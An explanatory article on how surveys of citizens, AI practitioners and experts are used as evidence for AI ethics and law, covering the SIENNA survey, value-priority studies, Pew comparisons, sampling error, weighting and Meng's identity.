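# Surveys of citizens and organisations as evidence for the ethics and law of AI

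## What these surveys ask and how answers are meant to support norms

Universities, governments, polling firms and companies run surveys on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence (AI). They ask people what AI systems should be allowed to do and who should answer for the harm these systems cause, often hoping to find support for a norm. An ethical norm is a standard of right conduct, such as fairness or privacy, whether or not the law requires it. A legal principle is a general rule that the law applies or could apply to AI, such as liability for harm or a right to have a human make a decision.

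In March and April 2019, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries and read them the statement "It's acceptable if people have a robot as a romantic partner". On average across the countries, 12% agreed and 72% disagreed, most of them strongly (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019, *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots*).

A reader might conclude that governments should ban such robots, or that companies should not build them. That follows only if the 72% is close to the share of all adults in those countries who would disagree. The people interviewed by telephone must also have understood the statement in roughly the same way and answered sincerely, and their disapproval must be a reason to forbid something.

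That last condition differs in kind from the others. "Most people disapprove" is a claim about opinion, which a better survey could correct. Concluding from it that companies should not sell these robots requires a further premise, for instance that the law should forbid whatever most people find unacceptable (philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought"). Some of the 72% may well reject that premise, just as a person can think adultery is wrong and still oppose sending adulterers to prison.

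It is easy to confuse finding something acceptable with thinking it should be allowed. Hamlyn and colleagues summarise their result as rejection of the idea that people "should be allowed" to have a robot partner, but the telephone interviewers had asked only whether it was acceptable.

### The steps from answers to a norm

Researchers first choose a population, the group whose opinion they want to know. It may be all the adults in a country or a narrower set of stakeholders, meaning anyone who makes, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system. It may also be adopting organisations, the firms and public bodies that use AI in their work. One employee, called the key informant, answers on behalf of each organisation.

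Researchers then draw a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a computer dials telephone numbers at random. Most AI surveys don't use probability samples. In *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found them in only 18% of 112 studies. A common alternative is the opt-in web panel, whose members volunteer to take online surveys, usually for payment. A probability-based web panel also works online, but its operator recruits members by random selection, for example from postal addresses.

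To make a sample resemble the population, researchers can set quotas, which are target numbers of respondents of a given kind, such as women aged 18 to 34. They can also weight the data, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. If a high-quality source gives the true figure for something the survey also measures, researchers can use it as a benchmark to check the survey's accuracy. This check is important for panels whose members chose to join.

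A sample is useful only if the people in it respond and pay attention, and if the questions make sense to them. Many surveys ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, as in the robot example. Others use a vignette, which is a short description of a case to judge, or a choice experiment (also called a conjoint experiment), in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In a deliberative poll, researchers question a sample before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss the issue.

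The answers must then be combined into one collective answer, and any procedure for doing this is an aggregation rule. The familiar rule is to take the majority answer. Hamlyn and colleagues instead averaged the 11 countries equally, so Greek opinion weighed as much as American opinion although the United States has about thirty times as many people. The inference from the collective answer to a norm comes only after these steps.

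### Total survey error

Survey methodologists have a framework for the errors that can affect an estimate. *The total survey error framework*, part of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, defines total survey error as the sum of errors in representation (whom the researchers talk to) and errors in measurement (what they learn from the conversation). Salganik's example is a survey of French adults about online privacy. The researcher has to infer the respondents' attitudes from their answers, and then the French population's attitudes from those of the respondents. Bad questions can make the estimate wrong even if the sampling is perfect, and so can a bad sample even if the questions are good.

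Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, divides representation and measurement into stages, and error can enter at each one. Representation runs from the target population to the sampling frame (the list or number range from which researchers draw), then to the sample they select and the people they interview. Measurement runs from the construct, which is what the researchers want to know about, to the question and the response.

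Errors also come in a systematic and a random form. Imagine 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The distance between their average result and the truth is the bias, and the scatter of the results around their own average is the variance. The usual measure of overall accuracy combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose one survey has no bias, but its results have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Another survey's results are 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. The typical error, the square root of the formula above, is 5 points for the unbiased survey and about 2.8 for the biased one. Salganik also concludes that a small bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces variance.

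In practice, researchers seldom know a survey's total error. Groves and Lyberg (2010) note in *Total survey error* that estimating its separate components places heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys do not attempt it. The margin of error usually reported with a poll covers only random sampling error. The total survey error framework also addresses only the accuracy of the estimate. If a survey free of every error gave the exact share of adults who find robot partners unacceptable, researchers would still have to explain how that share supports a norm.

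### The SIENNA telephone survey

The robot question comes from SIENNA, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2017 to March 2021 and studied the ethics of human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SIENNA set out to gather the views of citizens and experts through a survey, citizen panels, interviews and workshops before making recommendations. The University of Twente coordinated the project and commissioned the research company Kantar to run the survey.

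*The consortium's methodological handbook* (Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues, 2018) explains that the project chose telephone surveys because they would reach a more representative sample than an online survey and cost less than home visits, and because an interviewer could keep people engaged with difficult topics. The project had planned to include China but replaced it with South Korea after a new Chinese law required government consent for social surveys.

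Interviewers asked ten questions about robots and AI, using "intelligent machines" to mean both. Two questions measured awareness. About half of respondents had heard or read at least a fair amount about robots, and about half had heard or read as much about AI. The table gives the other eight questions.

| Question | Average of 11 countries | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be okay if robots in workplaces and public places looked and behaved like humans? | 29% agree, 52% disagree | Agreement from 17% (France) to 52% (South Korea) |
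| Is it acceptable to have a robot as a romantic partner? | 12% agree, 72% disagree | Agreement from 5% (Greece, Poland) to 30% (Netherlands) |
| Will intelligent machines communicate as well as humans within 20 years? | 63% likely, 36% unlikely | Likely: 49% (Sweden) to 78% (South Korea) |
| Will they be able to replace professionals such as doctors and lawyers within 20 years? | 45% likely, 53% unlikely | Likely: 31% (Germany) to 72% (South Korea) |
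| If they could do most human jobs, would inequality between rich and poor change? | 61% more, 11% less, 23% no difference | More: 50% (South Africa) to 71% (Spain) |
| If they were everywhere, would people have more or less control over their decisions? | 13% more, 55% less, 28% the same | Less: 39% (South Korea) to 66% (Germany) |
| If they spread, will the country be different in 20 years? | 80% completely or somewhat different | 65% (Greece) to 92% (Netherlands) |
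| How positive do you feel about their impact, from 0 to 10? | 46% positive, 30% negative, 23% neutral | Most positive: Netherlands (61%); most negative: France (43%) |

Only the two questions about robots resembling or replacing human company ask what is acceptable, while the others ask for forecasts or a general feeling. No question covers privacy, liability or discrimination, so the survey provides no evidence on most of the norms in AI ethics guidelines.

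To get a representative sample, Kantar dialled random landline and mobile numbers, called back at least five times when nobody answered, and picked one adult at random in homes with a landline. Even so, response rates ranged from 2% in Brazil, Germany and the United States to 8% in Sweden, and respondents were unusually well educated. In South Korea, 76% had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Correcting for education alone meant counting each South Korean respondent without a degree almost six times as much as each graduate. By Hamlyn and colleagues' figures, weighting inflates the variance in South Korea by a factor of 3.63, so the 1,000 interviews there are about as precise as a simple random sample of 275, with a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points either way.

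Weighting corrects only for the characteristics researchers include, here age, gender, education and employment. Religion was not included, although 68% of those who called religion important strongly rejected robot partners, compared with 42% of the rest. If the sample held ten percentage points too few religious people, the figure for strong disagreement would be off by less than three points. Non-response is a larger worry. Edwards, Maitland and Connor point out in *Measurement Error in Survey Operations Management* that it can cause bias when non-respondents differ from respondents in important ways. At a response rate of 5%, the majority against robot partners would disappear only if fewer than 49% of non-respondents shared the view, compared with 72% of respondents. That seems unlikely, though nobody interviewed the non-respondents to check. The split over whether machines will replace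 professionals is much less secure, since a shift of four points would erase it.

The main constraint on measurement was time. The questions on AI and robotics took a median of 4.2 minutes, or about 25 seconds each, including the definitions that interviewers read aloud. Kantar had tested draft questions on ten people in each of the Netherlands, Poland and South Africa, and simplified several that proved too hard. Interviewers asked everyone to respond to the statements about robots, including the 24% of South Africans who had just said they had never heard of them. They recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it, which probably made opinions look firmer than they were.

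The survey's summary and public announcement also misstate some of its results. On professionals, Hamlyn and colleagues' executive summary gives 53% as the share who thought replacement likely, whereas in the detailed results this is the share who thought it unlikely. The summary also reports that the 61% expected more inequality from "more widespread use" of machines at work, but the question asked them to suppose that machines could do most human jobs. The public announcement, University of Twente's *People prefer robots that look different from them* (2020), presents disapproval of humanlike robots as a preference, although interviewers had not offered a choice of designs and most South Koreans had accepted humanlike robots. These discrepancies support Dreksler and colleagues' advice to check a survey's detailed results instead of relying on headline statements.

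### The intended use and the coordinator's warning

The project planned to use the survey to help develop norms. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote that the results of the survey and the citizen panels would "inform the development of ethical guidelines and recommendations". Hamlyn and colleagues listed an ethical framework and a code of conduct for AI researchers among the tasks that would draw on these results.

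The coordinator, Philip Brey, added a foreword to the survey report, dated September 2020, a year after Kantar had finished its text. Brey warned that research into the public's views is "not meant to answer policy questions", though it can inform them by refining them or adding to them. The companion report on genomics, *Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (Hanson, Howard and colleagues, 2019), opens with the same warning, word for word.

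Some of Brey's reasons apply more widely than others. One is that short telephone interviews may have left people no time to reflect, which a longer survey would fix. Another is that nobody had posed the questions as policy questions, which better drafting could fix. But Brey's warning covers empirical research on public preferences in general, and better methods would not remove it.

By then the project had already written its framework, making little use of the survey. In *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics*, Brey, Jansen and colleagues (2020) mention the public opinion research among their earlier studies but cite none of its percentages. They saw no need to develop their own principles, because existing guidelines already showed "enough convergence". They adopted the seven requirements of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which include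 human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. None of the seven headings mentions inequality between rich and poor, which 61% of respondents had expected to grow. A drafter who used the survey as Brey recommends might have asked whether to add it.

In 2019 the OECD, the engineers' association IEEE and a Chinese ministry issued principles or guidelines for AI, as did the expert group. Brey and colleagues found nine principles common to the European, OECD and IEEE documents. These lists gave researchers specific principles to ask about, but left open whether the public shared them or how it would rank them when they conflict. For example, the EU-funded project AI4EU set up working groups to study how the European guidance was being applied, and one of them surveyed citizens. According to AI4EU's *A Survey on AI and Ethics*, that group wanted to learn what people thought of AI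 and what might increase their trust in it, which is a different aim from finding out whether the principles are right.

The lists only partly explain why surveys multiplied. Dreksler and colleagues record a steady rise in publications in a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. They also point to the wish to monitor AI's effects on society and to give the people it affects a say in how it is developed and governed.

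## Whose answers are sought: the public, practitioners and experts

To give the people affected by AI a say, researchers must first decide who those people are. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications affects the applicants, its savers, its staff and the engineers who build the system. The bank itself might also count as an affected party, with a manager answering for it. If these groups disagree, the choice of whom to ask partly determines which norm the survey will appear to support, so the choice is ethical as well as technical.

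*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) is about AI systems that would take their ethics from the combined views of society. Baum divides the problem into three questions: whose views count (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A survey meant to support a norm raises the same questions. It cannot settle standing by itself, because researchers must choose whom to ask before they can ask whose views should count. Baum notes that women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

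### People whom a survey cannot reach

Surveys of adults leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations cannot answer, although they may live with the results and could far outnumber people alive today. Animals cannot answer either. Baum also considers giving standing to sufficiently advanced AI systems, although copies of them could outvote everyone else.

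One remedy is a proxy who answers for people who cannot. Parents may do this reasonably well for their children, but it is harder to do for future people because the living have interests of their own. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving fast suits the occupants, while driving more slowly saves energy and benefits almost everyone else, including people not yet born. Asking today's adults how much the future matters would not settle how fast the car should go. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the rate at which people discount future gains and losses ranged from −6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (it does not matter at all). Much of that spread seems to come from how researchers measured the rate.

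The freedom to choose whose views count can also be abused. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system by manipulating the societal values it is meant to follow. In the extreme case, they could use fertility policy or genocide to change who makes up society. A much milder equivalent in survey research would be an organisation commissioning a survey of whichever group is likely to give the answer it wants.

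### Twelve values and three groups

Several studies compare the public's answers with those of people who build AI. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) provides the baseline for later work. It surveyed three groups. The first was 743 people whom the survey company Qualtrics recruited to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The second was 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for training AI. The third was 175 AI practitioners.

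Jakesch and colleagues took most of their 12 values from published AI ethics guidelines and added the system's performance as a value. In pilot studies, participants had trouble with the guidelines' terms "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the survey used "safety" and "social good" instead.

Participants first picked the five values they thought most important for AI systems in general. They then rated how important seven of the values were in particular cases: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants will repay a loan, a marketing company choosing advertisements and a streaming company recommending films. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict, for example when treating everyone equally would make a system's predictions less accurate.

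Participants had to identify the system described in each case, which served as an attention check. Removing everyone who failed more than one check left 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. The public sample lost 31% of its members, compared with about 20% in the other two groups. The original public sample of 743 matched the census, but the 516 who remained may not.

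In the public sample, 76% put safety in their top five values, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When rating the values in particular cases, practitioners also gave them less importance on average. They rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, once the analysis held other characteristics constant, even though they chose it more often. The two tasks need to be read separately because choosing a top five measures a value's priority relative to others, while rating measures its importance on its own.

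When values conflicted, most people in every group preferred safety to autonomy and transparency, and privacy to performance. The public sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. Taking the groups together, participants favoured performance for the clinic and the streaming service, but fairness for the bank and the advertisements.

The make-up of the groups explains only part of the gap. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important, and a smaller share of practitioners were women (40%, compared with 52% of the public sample) or Black (2.2%, compared with 15%). Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Politics explains about 27% of the difference over fairness, because liberals favoured fairness more and made up 52% of practitioners but only 26% of the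 public sample.

The gap is also fairly small. Ratings in the reference group averaged about 0.8 for most values, and practitioners' ratings were 0.05 to 0.10 lower on every value except autonomy, where they did not differ. Ratings of fairness and accountability were 0.18 lower for the streaming service than for the bank. Group, case and personal background together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in the ratings. The rest reflects disagreement among people with similar backgrounds, differences that the survey did not record, and noise.

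The way practitioners were recruited casts doubt on one of the two main findings about them, their preference for fairness. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer on Twitter for a survey about AI ethics probably care more about fairness than the average engineer does, which may partly explain the preference. The practitioners' lower importance ratings are harder to explain this way, because such volunteers would probably rate ethical values highly.

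### Optimism, regulation and consent

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a probability-based panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. No list of AI experts existed, so Pew compiled one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. It identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, and 12% responded. Since nobody knows the make-up of the profession, Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and describes them as representing only those who replied.

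Loakman and Lin (2026) ran a smaller survey in 2025, reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. They recruited academics, industry professionals and members of the public through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and the survey-exchange site SurveySwap. They excluded some respondents, including self-described practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, which left 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The practitioner group combined academics and industry professionals, so the results cannot show whether the two disagree.

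| Survey | Opinion | Public | Experts or practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| McClain and colleagues | AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| McClain and colleagues | I want more control over AI in my life | 55% | 57% |
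| McClain and colleagues | Government is more likely to regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI's effect on society is negative now | 83% | 46% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI's long-term effect on society will be positive | 10% | 33% |
| Loakman and Lin | Companies should not train AI on public data without consent | 90% | 64% |

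Both surveys found practitioners more optimistic than the public, and both found inaccurate information among the leading worries. The gap is more credible because it runs the same way in two such different samples, but this agreement does not establish its size or how optimistic either group is. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 51% of practitioners expected AI's long-term effect to be negative, compared with 15% of Pew's experts. The surveys differ in country, year, recruitment and definition of a practitioner. Pew also asked about the United States over 20 years, whereas Loakman and Lin asked about society over roughly ten. It is impossible to tell how much each of these differences contributes to the disparity in results.

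Loakman and Lin's sample is more open to response bias than Pew's. They criticise Pew for surveying members of a panel, which they think creates a substantial response bias, but Pew selected people at random and weighted their answers. Only about 3% of the people Pew originally approached ended up answering, which still leaves room for bias. Loakman and Lin recruited on Reddit, where respondents select themselves, and 30% of their public respondents worked in technology. They also surveyed only 76 practitioners, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

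The result on training data bears most directly on law. Only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit informed consent, compared with 31% of practitioners. The question did not mention copyright, although Loakman and Lin present the result as a finding about copyrighted material. Someone who objects to companies using their social media posts may be thinking of privacy, which would call for a different law.

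Pew's finding that both groups fear too little regulation is also little evidence of what they think about any particular law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what AI researchers and the public think governments should do about AI systems that could have experiences of their own. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public favoured regulating now (average 0.81), while researchers were close to neutral (−0.09). Both groups rejected the option of never regulating.

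### The case for giving experts more weight

The simplest argument for favouring experts is that they know more. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public, though nobody can yet check that forecast. Experts also thought people encountered AI much more often than people themselves reported. Expert knowledge is relevant when a proposed norm depends on what AI can do or where companies already use it.

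Many ethical questions also require a judgement that technical knowledge does not supply. An engineer may be able to estimate how much accuracy a bank would lose by treating applicants more equally, but whether the loss is worth accepting is a different question. Jakesch and colleagues found that people familiar with machine learning did not have different priorities from everyone else, whereas those familiar with research on users rated most values as more important. Both kinds of familiarity were self-reported, but the result does not support the idea that technical knowledge corrects the public's values.

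Interviews give some idea of how practitioners reason. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, gave ethical dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. The researchers expected participants to weigh the 12 values from Jakesch and colleagues' survey. Most participants rarely did so, and many relied on the law, company policy or the demands of their job. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is. But respondents who defer to existing law add little to a survey meant to help decide what the law should be.

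Experts also have interests at stake, and they disagree among themselves. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. The sample had about three times as many experts from universities as from companies. If those proportions were reversed, the overall share with little or no confidence would fall from 55% to about 44%, so whether it is a majority depends on the mix of experts surveyed.

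It is harder to show that experts give better ethical answers. Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting many people: they deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd may reach better answers than an individual. The second reason requires a standard for judging answers that is independent of the people consulted, and so does the claim that experts answer better. It will eventually be clear whether experts' forecasts about truck drivers were right, but no comparable test exists for their view that fairness matters more than performance.

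### The case for giving affected people more weight

Baum's first reason, that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, seems to favour asking those who bear the consequences. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) provides evidence that their views can differ from everyone else's. Across 20 trade-offs in using AI to decide on welfare benefits, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI. Claimants estimated non-claimants' views accurately, but non-claimants misjudged those of claimants, even with a financial incentive to get them right.

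A survey of the general public can hide such a difference. Suppose 10% of adults claim benefits, and 70% of claimants oppose AI decisions but only 40% of other adults do. Overall opposition is 43%, so a government could correctly report that most people do not oppose the system. It also could not rely on well-meaning non-claimants to speak for claimants, because non-claimants misjudged claimants' views.

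People who share a group's demographics may not be good proxies for its views. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 members of the US public with those of 100 people on *Time* magazine's list of influential figures in AI. Women and people of colour on the list often held different views from the same groups in the public. However, the researchers took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews rather than asking them the same questions as the public, which may account for some of the difference.

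The argument for surveying affected people also has problems. Everyone who pays taxes has some stake in a welfare system, so researchers who weight answers by how people are affected must decide how much each kind of effect counts. Applied consistently, this approach would give a large share of the weight to future people, whom no survey can reach. Affected people may favour their own interests, as when a loan applicant prefers a rule that imposes unreasonable costs on savers. Researchers also can't assume they know what an affected group will say. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who reported experiences of discrimination were as divided as everyone else between fairness and performance.

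Researchers can survey more people from a small group without giving that group extra weight in the overall results. Pew interviewed extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults to get more precise estimates for those groups, then weighted their answers to match each group's share of the population. A welfare agency could do the same with claimants and publish their answers separately. It would then know how far claimants and other adults disagree, and would have to explain why it followed one group or the other.

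## How citizens are sampled: random selection, web panels and other methods

A welfare agency that wants to survey benefit claimants already has a list of them, so it can pick names at random and write to those people. Researchers who survey people about AI seldom have such a list. Nobody keeps a list of everyone AI affects, and the United States has no register of all its adults that pollsters can use. Researchers instead draw samples from sources such as home addresses, telephone numbers, voter records or web panels. Every source leaves some people out, and many of the people it includes will not answer.

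### Five ways of finding respondents

For face-to-face surveys, researchers select people from a list of addresses or, where a country keeps one, a population register, and interviewers visit them. Nearly everyone can be selected, but people have become less willing to take part. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) gives response rates for two long-running American surveys. The response rate for the General Social Survey, which tracks social attitudes, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024, by which time some people were answering online. The rate for in-person interviews in the American National Election Studies fell from 70% to 33%. Face-to-face interviewing is the most expensive method because researchers pay wages and travel for each person they approach, and at a 33% response rate they have to approach about 4,500 people to get 1,500 interviews.

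Kantar dialled random telephone numbers for SIENNA. This method avoids travel and can reach almost everyone who has a phone, but few people agree to talk. Druckman and colleagues put the average response rate for telephone surveys below 10%. At the 2% response rate Kantar got in the United States, a thousand interviews require at least 50,000 working numbers.

American pollsters can also draw names at random from a voter file, a database of registered voters built from official records. Fox News used one in May 2026 for a poll on AI regulation. Interviewers spoke to 109 people on landlines and 635 on mobile phones, and another 258 answered online after receiving a text message (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A voter file contains some information about people who don't respond, which helps pollsters see who is missing. But it leaves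 out adults who have not registered, including immigrants who cannot vote but whose loan applications an AI system may assess. Non-response is also severe. High-profile political polls often have response rates of only 1% or 2% (Bailey and Brick, 2024, *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*).

Probability-based web panels in the United States usually recruit by post, using the postal service's nearly complete list of residential addresses. Some operators lend tablets to people without internet access or interview them by telephone. Non-response builds up in stages, because people can decline to join, leave later or ignore a particular survey. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, cite an analysis of 23 such panels, which on average recruited fewer than 20% of the people they approached. If 20% join, 60% of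 those stay and 80% of those who stay answer a given survey, the overall response rate is just under 10%. Recruitment is costly, but the operator can spread the cost over many surveys.

Opt-in web panels recruit people through sign-up pages, at the end of other web surveys, and through advertisements on websites, search engines and social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Variation in online nonprobability survey design*. They miss the roughly 5% of American adults who don't use the internet, and the much larger group who would never join a panel. They have no response rate in the usual sense, since nobody knows how many people had the chance to join.

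What happens after people join a panel is often just as unclear. In a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer gives the example of software, used by some companies, that sends each member to the first survey they qualify for. If a survey of beer drinkers comes first, the political survey after it will contain no beer drinkers, and the researcher who commissioned the political survey will not know this.

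Opt-in panels are cheap and fast. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, ran a six-minute survey on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They paid $1,600 for 800 responses balanced by gender and received them all within two and a half hours. A sample of 800 matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity cost $2,784 and took 49 hours.

### The effect of an interviewer

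In a face-to-face survey, the interviewer can see that a human is answering. But when people answer to an interviewer, in person or by telephone, they want to make a good impression, so they tend to over-report what they think is admirable and under-report what they think is shameful. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. Ivanovska and colleagues note that web surveys can reduce it because they feel more private, although respondents may also skip more of the sensitive questions.

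The effect of an interviewer on answers about AI probably depends on the question. Few people would be embarrassed to say that companies should pay for the harm their AI systems cause. It is harder to tell a stranger on the telephone that having a robot as a romantic partner is acceptable, so SIENNA's 12% may be lower than a web survey would have found. Some people may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they value accuracy over equal treatment in a bank's system. These are guesses about the direction of the effect. Neither survey can measure its size, because SIENNA used only telephone interviews and Jakesch and colleagues used only online questionnaires.

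To measure the effect of the interviewer properly, a survey has to assign people to a method at random. The General Social Survey came close to this in 2024, when it offered some people the web first and others an interview first, then switched those who had not responded. Comparing the online and telephone answers in the Fox News poll would not work as well, because people who respond to a text message may differ from people who answer a call, and the comparison could not separate that difference from the effect of the interviewer.

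### Quotas and weighting

The members of a web panel rarely match the population, so researchers correct the sample with quotas, weights or both. Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a degree, but 60% of a panel's members do. A researcher asks 1,000 members whether banks should have to let a human review every loan refusal. Half of the 600 graduates and 70% of the 400 non-graduates say yes, for a total of 580 people, or 58% of the sample.

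To weight the sample, the researcher divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Each graduate counts as 40/60, or 0.67 of a person, and each non-graduate as 60/40, or 1.5. The weighted result is 62% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70%). With a quota, the panel company would stop accepting graduates once it had 400 and continue until it had 600 non-graduates, which would give the same figure.

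Both corrections assume that graduates on the panel think like graduates in general, and likewise for non-graduates. Suppose instead that, in each education group, 60% of panel members use AI every day, compared with 30% of the population, and that daily users are 25 points less likely to want human review. The panel then understates support for human review by 7.5 points in both groups ((60% − 30%) × 25 points). True support is 69.5%, but weighting by education only raises the estimate from 58% to 62%.

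Weighting by AI use as well would fix the problem in this example, but only if the researcher thought of it and had a reliable figure for how many adults use AI every day. Censuses measure age and sex, but not trust in technology companies or willingness to take surveys for money. The right variables also depend on the question. For example, Druckman and colleagues say that gender matters for estimating how confident Americans are in their understanding of politics, but not for estimating turnout. A survey of AI ethics may cover privacy, liability and robot companions, and each topic may need different quotas.

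A more elaborate method estimates each person's chance of taking part and gives more weight to people whose chance was low. Brick, in Bailey and Brick, points out that this assumes everyone has some chance of taking part. People who would never join a panel have none, so weighting cannot supply their answers.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error that selection causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any sample:

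error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

- The error is the sample average minus the population average. For a yes/no question, it is the difference between the percentage of the sample and the percentage of the population who say yes.
- N is the number of people in the population, and n is the number in the sample.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, which shows how much people differ. For a yes/no question it is at most 0.5, when opinion is evenly split.
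- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely.

To derive the formula, we give everyone in the population a number R, which is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if not, and call their answer G. The average of R is the sampling fraction f = n/N. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by f, so the error equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to be in the sample, but only if their answers are true.

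In a hypothetical survey of 2,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, opinion is evenly split, so σ = 0.5, and ρ = 0.0002. The middle term is about 360.6, so the error is 0.0002 × 360.6 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size has a standard error of 0.5/√2,000, or about 1.1 points. By Meng's formula for effective sample size, the survey is about as accurate as a random sample of 190 people.

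In this example, even a correlation of 0.0002 means that supporters are about 16% more likely than opponents to be in the sample, so the survey contains 1,072 supporters and 928 opponents instead of 1,000 of each. People who join a panel could easily differ that much from people who don't. Under random selection, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, which is 0.00006 here.

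A larger sample from the same panel would not correct this bias. If supporters remained 16% more likely to take part, a survey of 20,000 people would still be 3.6 points off, but the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.7 points instead of 2.2. Meng describes this paradox, in which more data makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ, the correlation between taking part in a survey and giving a particular answer, from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. They also need to know the true answer from another source. Meng used a large academic survey and the official count to estimate ρ for the 2016 US presidential election, and found a value of about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people are about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400. Surveys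 of AI ethics cannot be checked in this way, because there is no official count of opinions such as whether a human should review loan refusals.

The identity also applies to surveys that begin with random selection. If only 2% of the people selected respond, they have in effect chosen themselves, and ρ may be far from zero. This is Bailey's main argument in Bailey and Brick, which contains a separate essay by each. Bailey distinguishes random contact from a random sample, and describes a Pew poll in which, before weighting, the share of young people was 10 points too low and the share with postgraduate degrees 12 points too high. Brick accepts that non-response can bring bias back but still sees an important difference between probability samples and opt-in panels. With a probability sample, researchers know whom they approached and something about the people who refused, whereas with an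 opt-in panel they have data only on those who answered. Brick adds that many studies have found fairly small biases in probability samples despite low response rates.

### Comparing web panels with known figures

In 2021, Pew tested probability-based and opt-in web panels, as Mercer and Lau (2023) report in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. It put the same questions to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability-based panels, including Pew's own, and three opt-in sources. Pew weighted all six samples in the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, on topics such as health, work and voting.

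On average, estimates from the opt-in samples were 5.8 percentage points away from the benchmark, compared with 2.6 points for the probability-based panels. All three opt-in samples were less accurate than any of the three probability-based panels, with average errors of 5.0 to 6.4 points compared with 2.3 to 3.0. The gap was wider for some groups. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the average error was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the probability-based panels, and among Hispanic adults the figures were 10.8 and 3.6.

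The exception was turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which all three probability-based panels overestimated by 8 or 9 points. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point, and the third was 3 points too high. People who accept a postal invitation to join a survey panel seem to be unusually engaged in civic life, and Pew's weighting for volunteering and voter registration did not remove the problem. This could skew results on AI regulation if engaged citizens favour government action more than others do.

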